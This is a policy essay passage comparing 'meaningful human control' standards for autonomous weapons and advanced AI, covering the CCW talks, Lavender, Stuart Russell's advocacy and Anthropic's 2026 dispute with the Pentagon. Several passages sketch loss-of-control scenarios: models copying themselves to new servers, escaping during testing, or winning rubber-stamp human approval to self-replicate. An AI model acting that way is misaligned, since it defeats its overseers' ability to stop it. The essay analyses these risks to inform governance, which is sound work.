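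Keeping war separate still has a drawback, because it lets a government sound strict about AI in one forum while defending its freedom to use AI weapons in another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented harms.

Their argument is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as unresolved, because experiments on individual readers cannot show how officials set agendas, hire experts or spend money.

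The extinction campaigns probably changed official priorities on expertise more than on anything else. In 2023 Britain put an initial £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. It did not set up a similar public institute to test targeting software. Some of the engineers who joined the AI Safety Institute might have been willing to do that work, but they would have needed access from the defence ministry, and nothing suggests that the ministry was about to grant it.

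Attention to other AI harms may also have reduced attention to catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that disputes over bias and similar harms made "safety" a toxic word to the Trump administration, so officials stopped listening to warnings about extinction too. This is one commentator's impression of Washington, and it is supported by no more data than most versions of the displacement claim.

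The evidence mostly suggests that governments left military AI off official agendas because they wanted to keep their armies and intelligence services free of outside rules. The extinction campaigns bear less blame, but they had the attention of presidents and prime ministers in 2023 and asked for nothing on military AI in either the pause letter or the extinction statement. Governments that wanted to leave it out therefore did not have to refuse, though they probably would have.

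## Whether one standard of human control can cover weapons and advanced AI

Stop Killer Robots and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines both ask for "meaningful human control". Their meanings overlap, but an army or a laboratory could satisfy one and fail the other, so governments may not be able to write a single rule for both armed drones and AI systems that might escape their makers' control.

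### How the phrase travelled

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British group on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots. In 2013 the British government was assuring critics that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 asked how much control that meant, and called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. It reasoned that a machine that uses force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer indicates a target does not really control the machine either. The word "meaningful" was therefore meant to rule out empty approval, a decade before the Israeli army's Lavender system became publicly known.

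Diplomats in Geneva never adopted the phrase, but they argued for years over its content. Under a draft of July 2024, a weapon that needed "only nominal" human input after activation still counted as autonomous. Article 36 (2024) supported this wording because it would stop governments from exploiting a loophole in bad faith, but the draft of December 2025 omits it. A draft of November 2024 prohibited the use of weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch. The draft still called for such control in January 2026, but Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the text did not clearly ban weapons that lack it.

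The chair had also moved the demand for control from the part of the text restating existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. The move suggests that control is a duty beyond existing law, which Türkiye expressly denied when it accepted the final text.

The requirement that people can predict, rely on, trace and explain what a weapon does had dropped out of the draft text by January 2026. In August the ICRC found it in the new draft and urged states to keep it. Human Rights Watch reports in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that it disappeared again in the last days of the talks, and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

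Human Rights Watch wrote in its January statement that the substance mattered more than the exact term. So the campaign to ban autonomous weapons was ready to drop its own phrase a few months after a newer campaign had adopted it.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses the phrase "meaningful human control" three times in its main passages. The signatories warn that people will find it increasingly hard to exert such control over AI. The example on weapons would forbid killing people without meaningful human control, and the red line on termination would forbid building AI systems that people cannot stop immediately if they lose that control.

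The organisers hesitated for some time over the word "extinction", but left it out because they believed most of the heads of state and organisations would refuse to sign a text that included it. They wrote instead about losing meaningful human control, which they see as the step before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction. Early contacts with signatories had also suggested that policymakers and the public found loss of control more concrete. The organisers did not mention the weapons campaign in this explanation. They may have come across the phrase "meaningful human control" in discussions of the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 list of principles that they cite for the line on termination.

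Some supporters were disappointed, while others thought the word "extinction" only makes people dismiss the whole subject as science fiction. The choice seems to have been a good one for collecting signatures. But the phrase appeals to people partly because it leaves so much open. A former defence minister may think of a commander with a drone, while a computer scientist may think of an off switch.

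### What a commander needs and what a developer needs

For a weapon, control concerns a particular attack. Article 36 describes it as control over when, where and how someone uses a weapon, against whom or what, and with what effects. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) groups the requirements into three: operators must understand how the system works; the technology must be predictable and reliable and let the operator intervene; and the army must limit the area, the time and the types of target.

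The limits on area and time can partly make up for what a commander doesn't know. Suppose a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and scans a strip one kilometre wide, over a district with 1,000 people outdoors per square kilometre, and its software mistakes one civilian in 100,000 for a fighter. In ten minutes the drone scans about 17,000 people and has roughly a one-in-six chance of misidentifying a civilian. In an hour it scans 100,000 people and makes one such mistake on average, and in six hours it makes six. The commander never sees these people but can decide beforehand how much risk to accept. This only works if the commander knows the error rate and knows that it holds in that district. The predictability requirement, which states cut from the final text, would have helped with this.

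Someone must also answer for the attack afterwards. Stop Killer Robots told delegates in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they meaningfully control it, and that a working understanding of the system is a key part of control.

For advanced AI, the Global Call's organisers mostly use a different standard of human control, which is that people can correct a system or shut it down, whatever it is doing. This standard does not require anyone to predict every answer from a general-purpose model, which may do thousands of unrelated tasks in a day. The organisers describe the 2018 guidelines as an obligation to shut down any AI system once people can no longer ensure meaningful control over it. Their own red line goes further, turning that duty to act after control is lost into a proposed ban on developing any system that people could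 not shut down immediately.

That makes sense for a system that can copy itself. If a model and each of its copies make one new copy every hour, there will be about a thousand copies after ten hours and about a million after twenty, provided they find computers to run on. A time limit is a useful safeguard for the drone because its expected mistakes only double when the time doubles. But enforcing a limit on the model a few hours late may achieve very little, so the important thing is to prevent the first copy.

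Neither kind of control guarantees the other. A gun crew cannot call back an artillery shell, but most people would say that a human controlled the attack because the commander chose the target, the place and the moment. The shell would still fail a test that required someone to be able to stop it at once. A chatbot's operator, by contrast, can switch it off in a second, although nobody can fully explain or predict what it writes. If an army connected the chatbot to a gun, the off switch alone would not satisfy the weapons campaign.

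The two meanings of human control share some engineering. Under the draft that states were discussing on 1 September 2026, only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and people could deactivate the weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). These requirements are close to the Global Call's red lines on self-improvement and termination, and a designer might use similar methods to meet both, such as settings that the software cannot alter. But the draft's duty to assess whether an attack is legal has no obvious counterpart for a model that writes code and answers letters. Laboratories can limit which computers a model reaches, but this does not show them what it will do on those computers.

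Even the shared engineering can cause trouble in war. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood the rule about mission changes to allow a weapon to act by itself, including to protect itself, within limits a human had already approved. Any army would want a drone to dodge a missile. But its designers then have to build a machine that resists the enemy's attempts to disable it yet always lets its owner disable it, and people who worry about loss of control doubt that anyone can reliably do this with a very capable system.

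### Four cases

The treaty that Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want would create a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would ban autonomous weapons that operate without such control or target people, and regulate the others. The text that the CCW's experts adopted on 4 September 2026 has a narrower purpose, and its main definition now refers to attacks that result in loss of life, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Global Call's red lines are only examples, and none of these texts is in force. The table shows how each would probably apply to particular cases if governments made it binding as written.

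| Case | The campaign's proposed treaty | CCW text of September 2026 | Global Call's weapons example | Global Call's behaviour examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition that picks out people itself | Banned, because it targets people | Covered, but illegal only if it cannot comply with the laws of war | Banned unless a human has meaningful control and is clearly accountable | Perhaps banned, if nobody can stop it after launch |
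| Lavender-type list that a human approves | Not an autonomous weapon, but the general duty of control could apply | Probably not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Automatic missile defence | Covered, and legal under meaningful human control | Covered if it is able to kill, and legal within limits | Not covered while it shoots only at missiles | Not covered if its crew can switch it off |
| Model that copies itself without permission | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Banned, including its development |

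The loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, is the only case that clearly concerns both movements, but they would treat it differently. The campaign to ban autonomous weapons would ban it however carefully an army used it. The Global Call's example red line forbids killing without meaningful control but has no separate ban on targeting people, so an army might comply if its commander confined the drone to one stretch of trench for five minutes and took responsibility for the result.

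The Global Call's red line on termination may be stricter than its red line on weapons. Nobody can immediately stop a drone that keeps flying after jamming cuts its radio link. Read literally, the termination line would forbid anyone to develop such a drone, or any missile that uses AI to steer and cannot be recalled. The organisers probably did not intend this. The milder rule in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would allow a drone that deactivates itself after twenty minutes.

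Automatic missile defence is the easiest case, and it shows that even the campaign doesn't ask a human to approve every shot. Human Rights Watch names Israel's Iron Dome and the American Phalanx gun among existing systems that have some autonomy but limits on their targets, location and time of operation. Such systems can still kill people, as in 2003, when an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet over Iraq after its software classified the aircraft as a missile, killing both airmen. The September text would cover a defence system like the Patriot, whatever its intended purpose, but might not cover an interceptor that could never cause a death.

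The Lavender-type list is the hardest to classify. An officer approves each name and someone else drops the bomb, so the software and the aircraft together cannot attack without human intervention. However, a late change to the definition makes that conclusion less certain for other systems. Earlier drafts required "functionally integrated" components, and Article 36 (2025) had warned that the phrase "integrated combination" might suggest that all the components had to be in one physical unit. The adopted text only requires components "operating together", which the chair thought meant much the same as the earlier wording.

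In a modern military network, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever weapon is nearest may attack, with the roles changing from hour to hour. Under the older wording of the definition of an autonomous weapon, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. In EJIL: Talk!, the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that under the new wording, equipment may count merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. If he is right, an army that connected a Lavender-type target list to armed drones might bring the list within the definition. The connected system would count even if an officer approved every strike, provided the drones were able to attack without approval.

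The campaign's general duty would deal with such lists more reliably, since it applies to the use of force and not to a type of machine. Human Rights Watch proposes it partly to close loopholes that nobody has foreseen. Under it, a court could ask whether an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name had exercised meaningful control. In the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the line against mass surveillance and social scoring may fit best, since Lavender reportedly gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score based on surveillance. But that line was hardly written with bombing in mind, and an army could obtain its list in other ways.

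The weapons texts would not apply to a model that copies itself unless somebody had also given it a weapon, because the CCW is a convention about weapons. The weapons talks have also moved away from the kind of rule that such a model would require. On the last Thursday of the experts' session, the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing weapons and related matters. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some states rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The final text also lost its references to design and development, so it mainly governs what an army does with a finished weapon. A rule that starts to apply at that point would come too late for a model that might escape during testing.

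Together, the two movements would therefore ban drones that hunt people and AI models that copy themselves, but would still allow missile defence. Their proposals cover target lists most weakly, even though the testimony about use against people is most detailed for these lists.

### When a human approves without judging

Both movements rely on a human to give permission, and critics doubt that this is much of a safeguard. The argument became more prominent after Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar calls the refusal ethically valuable but objects that it seems to make the presence of an authorising human the main safeguard.

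Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, distinguishes control, which means that a person can intervene in time, from judgement, which means that a person works out whether a particular attack on a particular target is lawful in the circumstances. For instance, a civilian who takes part in the fighting loses legal protection only while doing so. An officer therefore has to know what the person is doing now, which a high score based on last month's phone records won't show.

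Autonomous weapons and target lists both weaken this judgement. With an autonomous weapon, people make a general judgement in advance and the machine applies it to situations they did not foresee. With a list, the officer receives a name that software has already marked as a target from a mass of data, without the context needed to interpret that data. Villar concludes that an officer's approval of such a name does not show that anyone has made the legal assessment.

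Villar accepts military AI that gathers and displays information for a person to assess, but not AI that tells an officer whom to attack. This distinction is useful but may be hard to maintain. A map that colours some houses red displays information, but a tired officer may well treat it as a list of targets.

Parts of Villar's argument go too far. Villar writes that machine-made target profiles prevent operators from understanding the context. The profiles do make it easier to decide without understanding it, but an officer with two hours, the original intelligence and the authority to say no could still reach a real judgement. Villar also describes the turn to such software as an attempt to make controversial weapons look legitimate, but offers little evidence about armies' motives. Armies have a simpler reason to want the software: it finds targets faster. The statement that AI does not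 infer context is also too broad, since today's models often infer it well, though it is unclear whether they do so reliably enough to decide who is a fighter.

The same criticism applies to advanced AI, where campaigners have discussed it less. The Global Call's line on self-replication forbids systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". An AI agent might ask an engineer 300 times a day for permission to copy itself to new servers. If the engineer spent 20 seconds on each request, they would finish in 100 minutes, and every copy would have explicit authorisation, but nobody would have considered whether the copies should exist. One reader of the Call made a similar point on a larger scale, imagining AI systems that take over research at the leading laboratories while humans stay nominally in charge. Those humans would still have an off switch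 but might no longer know when to use it.

### Rules for AI weapons in particular

Some researchers propose testing what the system does instead of asking whether a human was involved. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, researchers at Harvard and the US Army War College argue that weapons built on machine learning need their own regulations. Older autonomous weapons, such as the radar-seeking Harpy, follow simple rules and behave predictably. A model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests may misidentify them in a desert. Its behaviour may also change after an update, and its users may be unable to find out why it chose a target.

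The researchers propose extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria: it depends on machine learning in a way that brings such risks, and it contributes to decisions about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, "with or without human oversight". Because human oversight doesn't exempt a system, a Lavender-type list meets both criteria, and the researchers' table of examples includes Lavender and Project Maven. A loitering munition that recognises people with a neural network would also qualify. Missile defence that follows fixed rules would not, though the campaign's treaty would cover it. A self-copying model would qualify only if it helped someone use force.

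The researchers criticise "meaningful human control" because nobody has set measurable criteria for it, particularly in fast fighting or when many machines act together. They criticise the Pentagon's "appropriate" human judgment for much the same reason, and they consider warnings about superintelligence too far removed from the faults of deployed weapons. They want tests for each task, trials in unfamiliar surroundings, audits of failures and monitoring after deployment. They would prioritise performance in realistic conditions over explainability, because experts still lack good standards for explaining complex models.

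The disagreement over explainability is real, and Human Rights Watch tried hard to keep it in the Geneva text. Accurate software matters most to a civilian below a drone, but an investigator deciding whether someone committed a crime needs to know why the attack happened, which can't be learned from a good average accuracy score.

The proposal's second criterion is so broad that software for translating intercepted phone calls could count as advising on lethal force. This may be acceptable, since bad translations can get people killed and meeting the criterion leads to more testing rather than a ban. Enforcement looks like a bigger weakness. Instead of a fixed treaty, the researchers prefer a voluntary group of states that keeps revising its standards. This would be quicker than the talks in Geneva, but each government would test its own weapons with its own staff, so an army in a hurry would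 be judging its own weapons.

The researchers would ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions and from acting as "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers, regardless of human oversight. Removing the machine's role avoids the risk that a human approves its decisions without reviewing them carefully. Yet the researchers summarize the ban on AI generals by saying that command decisions should remain under meaningful human control. They consider that phrase impossible to measure, but still seem to need it for the decisions they care about most.

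### What each side could redraft

The weapons talks continue until 2028, Stanciuc reports, so the experts still have time to improve their text. They could restore the July 2024 sentence about "only nominal human input" and the later ban on using weapons without control. This would cover a drone whose operator taps "yes" to everything, but probably not a list of targets for a pilot to bomb, because flying the aircraft and releasing the bomb are more than nominal input, even if the pilot knows nothing about the person targeted.

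To cover the list, states would need something like the campaign's general duty of control over the use of force. That would be hard to agree on in talks that are limited to autonomous weapons and decide by consensus. States could agree on it more easily in a separate treaty or in rules on all military AI, but the governments that buy targeting software would then have little reason to join.

They would also have to say when approval is more than nominal. One way, suggested by the testing that the researchers recommend, is for an army to secretly add 100 names it knows to be wrong to the names its officers review, and count how many they reject. On the reported figures, Lavender's list held about 3,700 wrong names at its peak. If officers caught 5% of the errors, about 3,500 wrong names would remain. If they caught 60%, about 1,500 would remain, which is still a terrible number but would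 show that their review had some effect. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, but the test would still give a court or a defence ministry better evidence than a log showing that somebody pressed a button.

The organisers of the Global Call have more freedom, because their lines are only examples. They could extend the line on weapons to development and add the campaign's ban on targeting people. They could also add a line against attacking people selected by software unless a human has independently checked the evidence. Some signatories might object, particularly those whose employers sell AI to armed forces. A similar test of approval would strengthen the line on self-replication. A laboratory could mix in, among routine requests, a few that its engineers ought to refuse, and check whether they do.

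The line on termination needs the most careful work. The military powers will reject it if it covers every AI system that nobody can stop immediately, because that would forbid weapons that armies already use. But exempting weapons altogether would leave out the systems that could do the most damage if people lost control of them. A possible compromise is to allow weapons that shut themselves down after a short, fixed time and cannot extend that time or copy their software to another machine.

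## Where the two movements have worked together, and where they have not

Stuart Russell, one of the best-known scientists now warning about loss of control of AI, joined the debate over autonomous weapons because Human Rights Watch emailed him in February 2013, inviting him to support a new campaign against killer robots. He already belonged to the group's Northern California committee and had spent more than a decade working on ways to verify the nuclear test ban. He later founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, one of the three organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

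### From an email to *Slaughterbots*

Russell writes in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, that an email from Human Rights Watch puzzled him at first. Human Rights Watch warned that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns, and would lack the compassion that sometimes restrains soldiers. Russell suggested starting with a professional code that told computer scientists not to design algorithms that can decide to kill people.

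In 2015 he addressed the Geneva talks as an AI expert and compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program. A person writes the program and presses "start", but it soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and picks the moves itself. He thought engineers could already assemble such a weapon from existing parts. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace laureates had said it might take 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. The rights campaigners thought this danger was distant and the AI researchers thought it was close, the reverse of their positions in the later argument about extinction.

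Russell doubted that ethical arguments would persuade the governments that mattered, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that small drones that need no supervision could become cheap weapons of mass destruction, and that a million of them might fit in a shipping container. His precedent was a 1966 warning from American biologists and chemists to President Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon renounced those weapons three years later. Russell's speech was popular mainly with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, and the Americans and the British did not like it.

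He and others then tried to show how many AI researchers agreed. Their open letter of July 2015 called for a ban, and by Russell's count 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed it. The total grew slowly. In 2017 it was a little over 20,000, including 3,100 researchers, according to *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017).

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, organised a second letter in August 2017, this time from the founders and heads of nearly 100 companies in 26 countries, who warned that autonomous weapons would become "the third revolution in warfare". The signers included Elon Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Yoshua Bengio, who said the weapons hurt his "sense of ethics" and would probably lead to dangerous escalation. Diplomats were due to begin formal talks on the day the letter came out, but had to postpone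 them because a few countries had not paid their fees. At least two of the most prominent signers of the 2023 statement on extinction, Hassabis and Bengio, had therefore asked for action on autonomous weapons six years earlier.

The film *Slaughterbots* followed in November 2017. Russell made it with professional filmmakers and money from the Future of Life Institute, and showed it to diplomats in Geneva. In one storyline, the head of an arms company demonstrates a tiny drone that kills chosen people. In the other, unknown attackers use such drones against the US Congress and university students. Russell wanted the film to replace the *Terminator* pictures that newspapers kept printing, because they led people to think either that the weapons were science fiction or that the danger was a conscious machine that hated humans.

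The film reached millions of people, and stills from it gradually replaced pictures of the Terminator in press coverage. It worked less well on its first audience. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

### The Future of Life Institute's two causes

The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the superintelligence statement, and it has also kept working on autonomous weapons. In 2020 Anthony Aguirre described a weapons treaty as a rehearsal for governing advanced AI. He later told an international conference on autonomous weapons that the talks in Geneva were "a dead end" because Russia or another state could block them. He wanted the UN General Assembly to negotiate a treaty instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strong Support at Conference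 for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*. He also told Computer Weekly that a treaty would not stop any country from developing defences against such weapons.

Human rights groups were asking for the same change of forum. In October 2024, after Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics, the French directors of Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International and the head of a French arms observatory published a joint appeal. They wrote that Hinton had been warning about autonomous weapons for over a decade, and urged France to support efforts towards a treaty in the General Assembly. They left out his warnings about human extinction, which had made him much more famous by then. The rights groups were happy to use his authority on weapons, but we can infer little from the appeal about what they thought of his warnings about extinction.

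The Future of Life Institute has combined the two campaigns' demands. In *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, called for a worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons. He gave the weapons campaign's reason, that such weapons are an affront to human dignity, and reasons closer to Russell's, that they could escalate wars by accident and give terrorists cheap weapons of mass destruction. He also wanted all AI systems, armed or not, to be under meaningful human control.

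In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute cosponsored a forum in New York at which ministers and UN officials called for treaty negotiations to begin in November. The other sponsors were six governments, the UN human rights office, the International Committee of the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. On the day it published its account of the forum, the institute issued a statement urging pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement. The Elders also link the two causes, since two of their members, Mary Robinson and the group's chair, Juan Manuel Santos, signed the Global Call.

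When the November conference in Geneva agreed only to more talks, Tegmark sounded much like the weapons campaigners. ABC News quotes him as saying states thought it sufficient "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", while the weapons enable atrocities.

This cooperation is real, but much of it depends on one institute and a few scientists, notably Russell.

### Who signed the Global Call

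The Global Call's organisers list autonomous weapons among six areas of risk that came up at all their workshops. They held the workshops in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris, with officials from Britain, Brazil, India, Japan and elsewhere, researchers from AI companies, and civil society leaders. Their summary does not name any disarmament group among the participants, so it is unclear whether weapons campaigners or others raised the subject.

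As of July 2026, Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International were not on the list of organisations that had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and none of the three seems to have explained why. The Future of Life Institute was not on the list either, although Tegmark signed as an individual. An organisation may be missing because it disagrees, because its rules make joint statements difficult, or because nobody asked it to sign.

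A few groups from neighbouring fields did sign. The closest to a disarmament campaign is Peace Movement Aotearoa, from New Zealand. The CyberPeace Institute, which works on cyberattacks, the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, and the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group based in Thailand, also signed. Thibaut Bruttin, the head of Reporters Without Borders, signed as an individual. By contrast, at least fifteen of the roughly 90 organisations have AI safety, existential risk or catastrophic risk in their names. Many more of the signatory organisations study the dangers of AI than campaign against weapons.

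Stop Killer Robots and Amnesty join broad coalitions on AI. Both signed the June 2026 appeal against AI targeting, along with European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch, according to CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military*.

### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 Anthropic, which sold AI to the American military, tried to enforce a red line on autonomous weapons by contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers, but still prohibited them from using its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes these details from a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. The *Global Call for AI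 Red Lines* puts the contract's value at $200 million and cites the dispute as a sign that red lines are possible.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gave a different kind of reason for each limit. He called domestic mass surveillance incompatible with democratic values and wrote that some of it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

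Amodei's objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is not reliable enough and that proper guardrails do not exist yet. He thought such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and had offered to help the Pentagon make the technology more reliable. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. He accepted that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and said that the two limits had not slowed the armed forces' use of Claude so far.

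The Pentagon saw the limits as interference. Hegseth argued that they could compromise military operations, and he and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with "ideological posturing", in the words of Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's side had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a supplier's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that software will not refuse an order in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon's threats were harder to defend. It warned that it would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and that it might use emergency powers to force the company to drop its safeguards. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

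Employees of rival companies took Anthropic's side. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google, and the total later passed a thousand. About half the signers stayed anonymous. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company, party or advocacy group. A coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Google's parent company, Amazon and Microsoft sent a similar letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). When Anthropic sued, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in its support, according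 to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). They mostly warned about damage to the American AI industry.

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff on 27 February that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. That day he announced a deal with the Pentagon. The Intercept (2026) quotes him as saying the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force", but doubts that the public will ever see proof.

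OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", but it may not use them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The limit therefore depends partly on policy that the Pentagon writes itself.

OpenAI has two answers to this. The first is that the contract refers to the rules in force when both sides signed it, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by changing its policy later. But it is unclear how strict those rules were. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the directive that OpenAI's contract cites.

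OpenAI's other answer is that its models run only in the cloud and that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Keeping the models in the cloud would prevent some uses, because a drone cut off by jamming cannot reach a data centre. But a weapon with a working connection could receive its targets from a computer thousands of kilometres away. The company's staff and monitoring software are therefore more important safeguards than the location of the servers, and outsiders cannot easily judge how well the staff and software work.

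Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about the surveillance terms "misleading at best". On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data, the example Amodei had used. Nolan reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned anyway, saying that both lines had "deserved more deliberation than they got". Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", a phrase Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had used about Anthropic.

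### What the courts have decided

Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove the company's products. Because he used two different laws, Anthropic had to challenge the designations in two courts, which ruled in opposite ways. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the retaliation claim.

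The appeals court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The Pentagon feared that AI might stop when a supplier wanted it to, against the commander's wishes, while people who fear loss of control want AI that its owners can always stop.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would settle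 only how the government may treat a supplier, and would not make fully autonomous weapons illegal.

### Common ground, or a company setting the terms

Groups from both movements cited Anthropic's refusal as a reason for new law. Tegmark praised Anthropic and also OpenAI, which had not yet published its contract. But he added that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to put the red lines into law. Human Rights Watch told the governments then meeting in Geneva to respond by strengthening the draft treaty. *Anthropic's line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, called the company's caution about automated weapons "particularly significant" and connected it to the long campaign against killer robots.

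Other rights groups thought Anthropic had drawn its lines in the wrong place. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other American groups filed a court brief in March that supported neither side. In the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026), Maddy Batt of Tech Justice Law says that Anthropic's limits would permit the mass civilian deaths seen in Gaza and Iran, as well as mass surveillance of non-citizens inside the United States. Michael De Dora of Access Now says that neither a company nor the Pentagon gets to decide for itself which uses of AI targeting are lawful.

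The groups also say that Claude was already helping the US military commit war crimes in Iran. This claim goes beyond the public evidence, which does not show what part Claude played in any particular unlawful strike. Their argument about Anthropic's limits does not depend on this claim, because an army could run a system like Lavender without breaking either one.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) makes a related complaint that company red lines set "a remarkably low bar" and divert attention from the decision-support systems these companies are helping to build. This is another claim that one issue distracts from another, but here the distraction is fully autonomous weapons. Yet the Pentagon punished a company for insisting on even that low bar. A company that had also refused to help with targeting would presumably have lost its contract sooner, which is a good argument for putting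 such limits in a law that applies to every supplier.

### What still divides them

Anthropic's reason for its weapons limit would also stop applying if the technology improved enough, but the weapons campaign's objection to digital dehumanisation would still apply. The table compares the main parties' statements on weapons and on the software that most of the rights groups' complaints are now about.

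| | Fully autonomous weapons | Targeting software that a human approves |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | A treaty to ban some and regulate the rest | Wants binding law, and signed the appeal to halt its use |
| Future of Life Institute (Tegmark's February statement) | A worldwide ban | No specific demand |
| Global Call (example red lines) | No killing without meaningful human control | No separate line |
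| Anthropic | Not until they are reliable and properly overseen | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI | Not where law or policy requires human control | Not ruled out |
| Pentagon | Any lawful use | Any lawful use |

Stop Killer Robots (2026) told a summit on military AI in Spain in February that voluntary guidelines were not enough, and criticised states for moving too slowly towards "legal red lines". Its head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, applied the objection about digital dehumanisation not only to weapons but to every military tool that helps to select people for killing. Russell is less opposed to military AI in general. He opposes autonomous weapons that kill people, but thinks that AI could usefully detect surprise attacks and that scientists owe some help to the soldiers who protect them. The two positions are compatible on killer robots and missile defence, but could easily conflict over a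 system like Maven.

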